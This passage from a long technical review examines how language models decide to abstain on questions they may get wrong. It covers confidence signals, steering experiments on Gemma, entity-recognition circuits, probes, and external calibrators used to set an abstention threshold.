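| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |

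Accuracy on the questions each model answered is calculated here from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues give figures for Gemma and Qwen that are two to three percentage points higher and don't match those shares. With either set of figures, abstaining improved accuracy only modestly. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, and its accuracy rose by five percentage points.

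The researchers fitted a logistic curve relating confidence to abstention. For GPT-4o they report a slope of −4.87 and a midpoint of 77%, but these numbers come from different fits. The slope belongs to a curve based on confidence alone, whose intercept of 2.746 puts the midpoint at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The 77% matches a curve that also includes features of the question. A curve that combined the two reported numbers would predict that GPT-4o abstains on 79% of questions when its confidence is 50%, and on 35% when its confidence is 90%.

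| Fit for GPT-4o | Slope | Midpoint | Abstention at 50% confidence | Abstention at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | −4.87 | 56% | 58% | 16% |
| Confidence and question features | −5.26 | 77% | 81% | 34% |

Both curves show that GPT-4o abstains much more often when it is less confident, and that the rate changes gradually rather than at a sharp cutoff. The change occurs at different confidence levels in the two curves, so 77% is only a rough estimate of GPT-4o's own threshold.

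Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than the alternatives. On a measure of fit where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106. Question difficulty scored 0.019, the wording and topic of the question 0.017, and the availability of relevant Wikipedia text 0.005. These controls were fairly crude, though, because the measure of wording and topic captured only 23% of the variation in the questions' embeddings, and the Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions. All the predictors together scored only 0.139, so they left most of the model's abstention behavior unexplained.

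Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few to fit a curve well. But confidence may have little influence on behaviour in a model that almost never abstains, so the results apply only to models that abstain fairly often.

### Steering Gemma

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction computed from its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose one of the five options. For each question, they calculated a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option. They computed the direction by taking the average activations for 25 questions with high margins and subtracting the average for 25 with low margins. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction doesn't simply separate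 right answers from wrong ones.

On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. Abstention rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The effect peaked at layer 31, halfway through the network.

The steering was gentle, adding activations at most 6% of the usual size at that layer. Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, so Gemma wasn't abstaining just because the steering had disrupted it. The researchers compared these results with no steering, but not with steering in random directions.

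Accuracy changed much less than abstention did. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 335 answers at the low extreme, 198 of them right, and 930 at the high extreme, 499 of them right. The 595 additional answers were therefore right about half the time, so steering towards low confidence made Gemma withhold answers that were only slightly less accurate than those it still gave.

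Some of this weakness is expected, because Gemma's log-probability confidence had an AUROC of only 0.63 for predicting correctness. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, keeping the most confident third of answers would give an accuracy of about 67%. The steered model was less accurate than that. Steering mainly changed how often Gemma answered, and had little effect on how well it separated questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

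### How much of the effect is built in

The steering direction may represent something other than confidence, because the margin used to define it includes the probability of abstaining. The best answer and the abstention option had average probabilities of 64% and 12% in the high-margin group, and 29% and 27% in the low-margin group, so the groups differed in how close Gemma was to abstaining as well as in how sure it was of its answer. Steering along this direction could therefore change abstention even if the direction mostly represented a tendency to choose the abstention option.

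Kumaran and colleagues used activations from prompts with an abstention option so that the steering direction would come from the setting in which they applied it, as is common practice. But they concluded from a later experiment with stated thresholds that confidence measured alongside the abstention option already reflects the decision whether to abstain. When they measured GPT-4o's confidence with the option present, abstention had a correlation of −0.91 with confidence and only 0.11 with the threshold in the prompt. When they measured confidence beforehand, the correlations were −0.69 and 0.63. The margins they used for steering presumably also reflect the decision.

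The effect of steering is also harder to interpret because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option. Steering might have changed Gemma's estimate of whether a question was faulty rather than its assessment of its own knowledge.

Kumaran and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as how much of a drug's effect on strokes comes from lowering blood pressure. Their intermediate variables included the change in Gemma's margin and a "policy shift", the change in how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

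Each unit of steering towards high confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82 in total. The path through the margin accounted for 0.55 of this (67%), and the path through policy for 0.22 (26%). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

The direct effect that remained after including both variables was 0.32, or 39% of the total effect. The three percentages add up to 132%, so they aren't shares of a whole. Kumaran and colleagues explain that effects need not add up exactly when the outcome follows a logistic curve.

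A more serious problem is that the margin practically determines the outcome. Gemma always outputs the option with the highest probability, so it abstains when its margin is negative. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 37% and the abstention option 25%. Gemma would answer a question with those values, but any steering that lowered the margin by more than 12 points would make it abstain, whatever the direction represents. A direction that only favoured the number 5 would also appear to work through "confidence".

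Controlling for question difficulty raised the estimate to 71%, but it doesn't address this. The best answer's probability fell as the abstention option's rose (a correlation of −0.89), but this doesn't address it either, because raising the probability of one of the five options tends to lower the others. A better test would be to steer Gemma with only the four answers available, measure how its confidence changes, and check whether that change predicts its abstentions when the option to abstain is restored.

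The steering result doesn't depend on the mediation analysis. It shows that something in Gemma's activations halfway through the network strongly affects whether the model abstains. The later steering experiment on Gemma 4 31B makes it more likely that this is related to confidence, because that experiment used confidence measured before any mention of abstaining. But both models belong to the Gemma family, so the results may not hold for other models.

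### Telling models how confident to be

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to silently estimate the probability that their answer was correct, and to answer only if the estimate was above a stated threshold. Otherwise, they were to ask an imaginary all-knowing model for help. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike the small models that barely responded to stated thresholds. Confidence measured in the first phase also remained a strong predictor of abstention. For GPT-4o, adding it to a statistical model based on the threshold alone raised the measure of fit from 0.11 to 0.24. The threshold and confidence had effects of similar size.

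A model that follows the rule should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold equals its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a straight line to describe how each model departed from this. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was 1.80 times its confidence minus 97.6 percentage points. This gives a threshold of 46% at 80% confidence and 10% at 60% confidence, so GPT-4o often abstained when its confidence was far above the threshold.

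Among the other models, a one-point rise in confidence offset 1.49 points of threshold for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. At 80% confidence and average question difficulty, DeepSeek's coefficients put its switching point near 97%, which means that it was too willing to answer. Gemma's switching point was about 62%. Leaving out the fitted effect of difficulty lowers these figures to about 76% and 54%, which makes DeepSeek seem closest to the rule, but they then describe only questions that GPT-4o never got right in 20 attempts.

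The improvement in accuracy was small here too. For each 10-point increase in the threshold, the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers rose by only about one point.

How Gemma responded to the threshold depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so high abstention was not peculiar to the chosen prompt. But because they chose the prompt for its strong effect, the result shows that Gemma can respond to the threshold without showing how it usually does.

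### What the two confidence scores share

Stated confidence and log-probability confidence each helped predict abstention in all four models, even when the other was already in the analysis. The table shows the measure of fit for free abstention, with controls for question features in every column.

| Model | Controls only | With log-probability | With stated confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
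| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence predicted abstention about as well as log-probability confidence did, but it was much worse at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. It still contributed to predicting abstention after being recalibrated on other questions. It also helped in every model when the models were told what confidence threshold to use, though hardly at all in DeepSeek.

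Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that one process generates the answer and shapes the log-probabilities, while a second evaluates the answer and shapes the stated confidence. A single internal quantity could produce the same pattern if each score measured it imperfectly, a problem Westfall and Yarkoni describe. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that a separate evaluation isn't the only possible explanation for their results.

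They then applied linear probes to Gemma's activations just before it answered, using data from the first phase, when it couldn't abstain. At layer 37, the probes explained 58% of the variance in log-probability confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. With the activations included, each type of confidence added almost nothing to predictions of the other. The same probes failed at the end of the question, before Gemma had read the options, so the information they found just before the answer isn't only about the question's topic.

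The activations were much less informative about whether the answer was right. The best probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.59. When the researchers removed the part of this probe's output that the two confidence scores could explain, the remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance. They conclude that Gemma doesn't use any further, hidden information about its errors when it abstains.

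That conclusion is plausible, but the test could easily have missed such knowledge. The probe predicted correctness slightly worse than Gemma's log-probabilities, so it evidently didn't recover all the relevant information. With a stronger probe, the remainder might predict abstention.

The activations also contained information about abstention that neither confidence score captured. After controlling for both scores, they still predicted Gemma's later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77. Adding the full set of answer probabilities and the question features to the controls lowered this only to 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues describe the activations as a richer representation of confidence but leave open what the additional information is. Because this signal, which is present before the model answers, predicts abstention well but correctness poorly, it could also reflect how plausible the options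 look or a learned habit of declining certain kinds of choices.

Training a model to report its chance of being right may not close this gap. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other subjects, it tracked the consistency of their answers, meaning how strongly they favoured one option. A model that abstains only when its consistency is low will still answer questions on which it reliably gives the same wrong answer.

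### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Experiments on facts about people, films and other named things suggest a simpler mechanism, in which the model answers because it recognizes the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this mechanism in Gemma 2. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, to find features that respond to known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

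They found features that worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. One responded to the real film title "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented title "20 Angry Men". When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

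Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name feature weakened the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name, as well as triggering refusals. The feature may therefore affect both what the model recalls and whether it answers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related circuit in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how features influence one another by replacing parts of the model with a more interpretable copy, then tested the resulting hypotheses in the original model. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known names and known answers suppress them.

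When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs an apology that it has no record of him. For Michael Jordan, the known-name features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". Activating the known-name features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting the known-answer features for Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Underspecified".

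This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model declined to answer when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited those known-name features strongly enough. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

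The mechanism explains how a model can make a confident error while its system for declining works normally. The false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied may arise in the same way. The mechanism depends on the name, whereas a threshold rule depends on the particular answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects. Their method also gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

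### Testing the mechanism at natural strength

Ferrando and colleagues steered with activations about twice the size of the model's normal activations at that layer. Steering this strong may not reflect what a feature normally does, so *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the same two features at values that occur naturally.

The researchers paired a question about an unknown name with a similar question about a known one, and copied the unknown-name feature's value from the first prompt into the second. If the model declines because of this feature, the second question should then produce about as many refusals as the first. They also copied the feature's value from the second prompt into the first, to test whether replacing the original value reduces refusals.

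Che and Li reproduced the original findings that the features separate known from unknown names and that strong steering causes refusals. But copying the features' natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference in abstention between known and unknown names. They ran a similar test of the known-name feature on prompts that referred to famous subjects by a rare alias. Setting the feature to its value for the common name didn't restore the accuracy that the common name produced. The tests weren't simply insensitive, because they detected effects of a separate direction that controls whether the model refuses instructions.

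Because a single feature might carry only part of the model's information about familiarity, Che and Li also tested directions calculated from the difference in average activations between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting the natural value strongly affected abstention but removing it had a weak effect, which suggests that other components carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, removal had the stronger effect and insertion had a weak one, as one would expect if the direction contributes to abstaining but can't cause it alone.

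*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) also separates recognizing a name from declining to answer. It used questions about real places and invented ones, such as "Norlandia", whose capital the model was asked to name. A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B distinguished real from invented names perfectly from layer 5 onwards. The probe may have relied on how the invented names sound, although the activations also separated obscure real names from common ones (AUROC 0.993). Yet adding the direction from real to invented names reduced refusals, so the model made up more answers. Strengthening a sparse autoencoder feature for unrecognized names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals.

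A direction built from words in the model's output vocabulary that typically begin a refusal did increase refusals. Combining it with a direction for detecting invented names made Gemma refuse 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented names, while it wrongly refused about 2% of questions about real things. Gemma's activations therefore contained enough information for a much better abstention policy than the one it followed, but the researchers had to connect that information to refusal.

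Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication by Vicentino in a Qwen model. Steering a single feature did not improve calibration, but removing several features at once increased made-up answers. The increase suggests that such features help prevent errors, even if no single feature controls abstention.

No one has yet run the same test on the confidence direction of Kumaran and colleagues. They steered much less strongly than Ferrando and colleagues, by at most 6% of the activations' normal size, so they are less likely to have pushed Gemma into an unnatural state. But they scaled the steering to the size of the activations, not to the natural difference between high- and low-confidence questions. It is therefore still unknown how much of Gemma's ordinary abstention depends on that direction.

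## Recalibrating confidence and probe scores to set an abstention rule

Even when a model abstains badly, someone else may be able to use its confidence to decide which answers to release. Wang and colleagues did this in RiskEval by applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence, but they didn't recalibrate it first. A more careful approach uses graded questions to fit an external calibrator, which converts the score into a probability of being correct. The model plays no part in fitting the calibrator and has no access to it.

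### Fitting a calibrator

Researchers fit a calibrator on questions that the model has answered and someone has graded, then apply it to new questions.

The usual way to recalibrate log-probability confidence is temperature scaling. A model gives each answer a raw score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by calculating e^z for each answer and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T beforehand, giving softmax(z/T). If four answers have logits of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first has a probability of 85%, which falls to 61% when T = 2. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the standard way to choose T, which is to minimize the cross-entropy on the graded questions. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so confident errors count heavily.

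Moon used temperature scaling to examine how preference training affects calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the average overconfidence of four open models was 9 percentage points higher after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning. The best temperature, T, also rose in each model, from 2.19 to 3.57 in OLMo 3. After rescaling, the calibration error was nearly the same at both stages, so preference training had mostly made the probabilities more extreme.

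Researchers usually use one of two methods to convert stated confidence, P(True) or a probe's output into a probability that the answer is correct. Platt scaling uses logistic regression to turn a score s into σ(as + b), with a and b fitted to graded answers. Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right doesn't fall as the score rises, and fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the outcomes.

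Suppose five answers have P(True) scores of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so isotonic regression pools them and gives both a 50% probability of being right. The first gets 0% and the last two get 100%. These probabilities are far too extreme for a fit to only five answers, but a fit to hundreds can be useful.

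The number of graded answers needed for recalibration depends on the purpose. For token probabilities on mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that 50 examples reduced calibration error substantially. Moon needed more to set a threshold for OLMo 3 that scored better than declining every question at t = 0.75. The average score was −0.042 with 100 graded answers, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with all 2,540. Calibration error averages over all scores, whereas the threshold rule depends on accurate probabilities near 75%.

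### What recalibration can't change

A strictly increasing calibrator g preserves the order of the scores, so the 40 answers with the lowest scores are the same before and after recalibration. The rule "answer if g(s) is above t" is equivalent to "answer if s is above c", where c is the raw score that g converts to t. The calibrator determines c for a given t, but a wrong answer that scored above a right one still does after recalibration.

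In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied isotonic regression to the confidence that the reasoning model Qwen3-14B stated on TriviaQA. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013, but AUROC stayed at 0.825. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of scores, though it can shift AUROC slightly by giving neighbouring scores the same value.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two options, because it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer, although it never changes which answer to a question is most probable. Suppose one question's options have probabilities of 50%, 16.7%, 16.7% and 16.7%, and another's have 49%, 47%, 2% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, the top answers fall to 37% and 42%, so the second question ranks higher. The effect on AUROC is usually small.

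Recalibration can reduce calibration error so much that a low error is weak evidence that one signal contains more information than another. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe on its activations. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.758 and 0.756, but ECE was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. The paper concludes that the probe recovers well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when it states a number. But the probe's scores were fitted to labelled outcomes, and the stated confidence was not. Since the two ranked forecasts about equally well, fitting a calibrator to the stated confidence would probably have removed much of the difference in ECE.

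### Moon's external threshold

Moon applied this method to the 12 open checkpoints that had barely responded to thresholds stated in the prompt. Moon used isotonic regression to recalibrate the P(True) of each model's answers to 500 questions, and released an answer only if the recalibrated value exceeded t. To avoid testing the calibrator on its own training data, Moon split the questions into five parts and recalibrated each part using a regression fitted to the other four.

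The table compares this rule with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), and abstaining scores 0.

| t | Coverage, own decisions | Coverage, external threshold | Score, own decisions | Score, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

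Coverage falls as the threshold t rises, but this would happen with any fixed set of scores, even random ones, because fewer scores exceed a higher threshold. The fall is therefore not evidence that the model understands the threshold.

The improvement in score at t = 0.5 is real, and Moon found it in all 12 checkpoints. It probably came from answering more questions, since P(True) had no clear advantage in choosing which ones to answer. At t = 0.75 the difference could be due to chance. A perfect selector, which released every correct answer and no wrong ones, would have scored about 0.47 at every threshold. The external rule scored about two-fifths of that at t = 0.5 and about a tenth at t = 0.75.

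Without recalibration, using P(True) as a probability gave an average score of about −0.40 at t = 0.75, far worse than declining every question.

### When the same score means something else

In that test, Moon fitted the calibrator on the same mix of TriviaQA and PopQA questions it was later applied to. Moon then fitted it on one dataset and applied it to the other.

| Fitted on | Applied to | t | Score, own decisions | Score, external threshold |
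|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.5 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.26 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With the TriviaQA calibrator and t = 0.75, the rule released 29% of the PopQA answers. The score implies that only about half of these were correct, although the calibrator had given each at least a 75% chance of being correct.

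Suppose answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right 80% of the time on dataset A and 55% of the time on dataset B. A calibrator fitted on A converts 0.9 to 80%, so at t = 0.75, where each error subtracts 3 points, the rule releases these answers. For every 100 released, the total is 80 − 20 × 3 = 20 points on A and 55 − 45 × 3 = −80 points on B. If more than a fifth of the answers with this score come from B, the rule does worse than declining them all.

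A calibrator fitted on B converts the same score to 55%, so the rule withholds these answers on both datasets. Withholding them is correct on B but gives up 20 points per 100 answers on A. Fitting on the easier dataset therefore loses four times as many points here as fitting on the harder one. At t = 0.5, the rule would release the answers with either calibrator, and they would earn points on both datasets. Moon's results show the same broad pattern, with the largest loss when the calibrator was fitted on the easier TriviaQA questions and the threshold was strict.

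The ranking may be just as good on the new dataset, with only the cutoff in the wrong place. Correcting the cutoff requires graded answers from that dataset. Without them, an operator might do better by using the TriviaQA labels to choose a prompt. At t = 0.75, this method selected the prompt with the "I abstain" line for 11 of the 12 checkpoints, and the chosen prompts then beat the transferred threshold on PopQA. At t = 0.5, it mostly selected the prompt without that line, which did worse than the transferred threshold.

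The problem extends beyond P(True). *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* describes temperatures as highly specific to the dataset they were fitted on, and Xi and colleagues found the same for calibrators of stated confidence. Their isotonic calibrator had an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA but averaged 0.274 on three other sets of factual questions.

Some signals stay better calibrated than others on new datasets. Xi and colleagues also trained a linear probe on TriviaQA, using Qwen's activations between its reasoning and its answer. On EntityQuestions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73% to 27% but the probe's ECE stayed at about 0.014, so its scores must have fallen along with accuracy. Its ECE rose to 0.078 and 0.075 on the other two factual sets. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe's scores were still useful for ranking answers but were not calibrated as probabilities. *Zero-Shot Confidence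 Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports that token-probability confidence transferred between datasets where predictors trained on graded answers failed.

### Training OLMo 3 to follow a threshold

Moon used recalibrated P(True) to train OLMo 3 7B to abstain without an external rule. The training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

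The training data included each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions with no rule, with an instruction never to abstain, and with the rule at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. Under the rule, the target was OLMo's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded t, and "I don't know" otherwise. If OLMo had learned the rule in general, it should also have followed thresholds that weren't used in training. Moon later trained another version with four thresholds. The table gives the coverage of both versions and of the external rule, with asterisks marking thresholds used in training.

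| t | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64%\* | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31%\* | 27%\* | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0%\* | 0%\* | 1% |

The first version answered fewer questions at t = 0.3 than at t = 0.5, which would not happen under a threshold rule. The second version's coverage fell steadily as t rose, and it made inconsistent decisions on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at each unseen threshold to agree more with the external rule at that threshold than with the rule at neighbouring ones. They never did. At t = 0.75 it scored about the same as declining every question, while the external rule scored 0.036. Moon also gave the second version more training and ran it only once,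 so the extra thresholds may not fully explain the improvement.

Both versions mostly stopped abstaining after a small change of wording. At t = 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised coverage to about 93% in both. OLMo had apparently learned to link certain phrases with declining more than to compare its confidence with a number.

Moon also tested whether the training had taught OLMo about itself. A control version was trained to answer the same number of questions at each threshold, but another model's P(True) determined which ones. It chose questions about as well as the version trained on OLMo's own scores. Moon therefore calls what OLMo learned a "difficulty prior" rather than self-knowledge, which fits the evidence that models can predict one another's errors. Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, chose somewhat better when trained on its own scores than on another model's. Trained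 on its own scores, it also did better at the unseen threshold of 0.75 than it would have by declining every question. That test used one training run and 500 questions.

Training OLMo to state its recalibrated P(True) as a number was even less successful. In two of three runs, it stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. Its Brier score improved because it had been extremely overconfident, but the number was useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

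### Why consistent errors escape

Yax and colleagues had more success training models to predict their own accuracy, and also examined what the models had learned. They used science, medicine and arithmetic questions, and tested each model on topics left out of its training. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy before training. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73.

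Accuracy here is the probability the model gives to the correct option on each question. Consistency, also measured per question, is 1 − H/ln(M), where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. Its consistency is about 0.88 in both cases, because the formula doesn't depend on which option is correct. A rule that lets the model answer whenever consistency is above 0.75 would therefore let it answer in both cases.

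On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), but the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models science or medical questions, the models' predictions followed consistency instead.

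Consistency is still a useful signal, since a competent model is usually consistent because it is right. Yax and colleagues suggest that it is also the best signal a model has on unfamiliar topics, because the model may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. They compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, and tracking accuracy to what an observer learns by watching the model's performance on particular topics.

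By that comparison, the more accurate predictions are less introspective. Training also left the modified models unable to answer questions, so each predictor was in effect a separate copy of the model that had learned to predict the original's behavior. That makes the predictor more like an external calibrator than a model deciding whether to abstain.

Xi and colleagues found the same problem with another method. They asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, all the confidence signals they tested stayed high, with averages from 0.65 to 0.89. The linear probe averaged 0.67, so a rule with t = 0.5 would typically not have abstained on these questions.

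### Teaching a model to state a probe's score

A probe often ranks a model's answers better than the model's stated confidence does, and training can transfer that advantage to the stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, did this with eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In seven of them, linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88, while stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%. Cacioli used LoRA to train each model to state its probe's scores as its confidence.

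After the training, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination in models with up to 32 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap. This figure was calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to different confidence ratings rather than the rating it wrote. The improvement carried over to other question sets, with AUROCs of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA.

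Cacioli concludes that stated confidence is poor because little of the model's information about correctness reaches the position where it states a number. Activation patching supports this conclusion, since it worked in both directions at that position but did no better than chance in the middle of the question. The experiments don't identify which components carry the information.

The training might instead have taught the model to reproduce the probe's labels. The probe that supplied the training targets had learned from graded answers, so the model could have learned which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer would.

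Xi and colleagues' version of the method offers evidence for both views. They sampled Qwen's answers to TriviaQA questions, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained a model on the edited text. On other factual questions, this lowered ECE from 0.542 to 0.113 and raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.783. They also trained models to state either Qwen's original confidence or the frequency of each answer among its samples. Each model's stated confidence was closest to the target it was trained on. Training can therefore make a model state any of several numbers, so stating the probe's score doesn't show that the model believed that score before training.

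But some targets were easier to learn than others. Xi and colleagues also labelled each answer with the share of Qwen's attempts at the question that were right. This estimated Qwen's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe's score did, but the resulting model had an ECE of 0.227 on other factual questions, twice that of the model trained on probe scores. They think a model can learn the probe's ranking more easily because it comes from information already in the model's activations. Their tests with mixed targets support this. ECE was 0.145 when they kept the probe's ranking but replaced its values with those of the measured accuracies, and 0.233 when they used the accuracy ranking with the probe's values.

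The information was probably present before training, but it may not be self-knowledge. The probe mainly detected which questions Qwen could answer. It was much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.650. Xi and colleagues usually trained the base version of Qwen, while the probe was applied to the reasoning version. The trained model's stated confidence was therefore usually based on an estimate from a related model, although training the reasoning version worked nearly as well.

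*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained a second copy of its model on confidence targets shuffled among the questions, to check whether practice at stating varied numbers is enough to improve confidence. But a model that had learned only how difficult the questions are would also outperform this control. Training on the scores of another model's probe, as Moon did with another model's P(True), would better test whether the information is specific to the model. Another test would be to give the trained model a chance to decline without asking for its confidence. If it declined the same questions as before training, the training would have changed its stated confidence but not when it abstains.

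### Whether safe deployment needs self-knowledge

A calibrator uses labeled answers to convert a model's score into a probability that the answer is correct, much as marking a scale on a glass tube lets the height of the mercury be read in degrees. If this produces a good abstention rule, it shows that the score varies with correctness and that someone outside the model who has labels can use this. That person also sets the threshold and decides when to abstain. The model may have no access to the labels, the calibrated score, the threshold or the decision.

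A hospital or bank could reasonably reply that this doesn't matter, because it needs a system that withholds answers likely to be wrong, whether or not the model itself represents the reason. On this view, an external rule is even better, because the operator can change the threshold directly instead of relying on a new prompt to change the model's behavior. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argue that prompting alone isn't enough for good calibration in high-stakes uses, and that a small set of graded answers can be used to train a useful estimate of uncertainty. A different model could even produce the estimate, as with the general predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained.

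This reply is convincing for many uses, but it makes the safety of the system depend on the graded answers. Moon's threshold went from a small gain to a large loss when the questions changed, and an operator could not have detected this from the scores alone. The operator would have to keep grading a sample of the answers the system releases. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 55%, but detecting a fall from 80% to 74% would take many more. Where nobody can grade the answers, as with questions that experts can't yet settle, the operator can't fit or check the calibrator and has to rely on the model's own assessment of what it knows.
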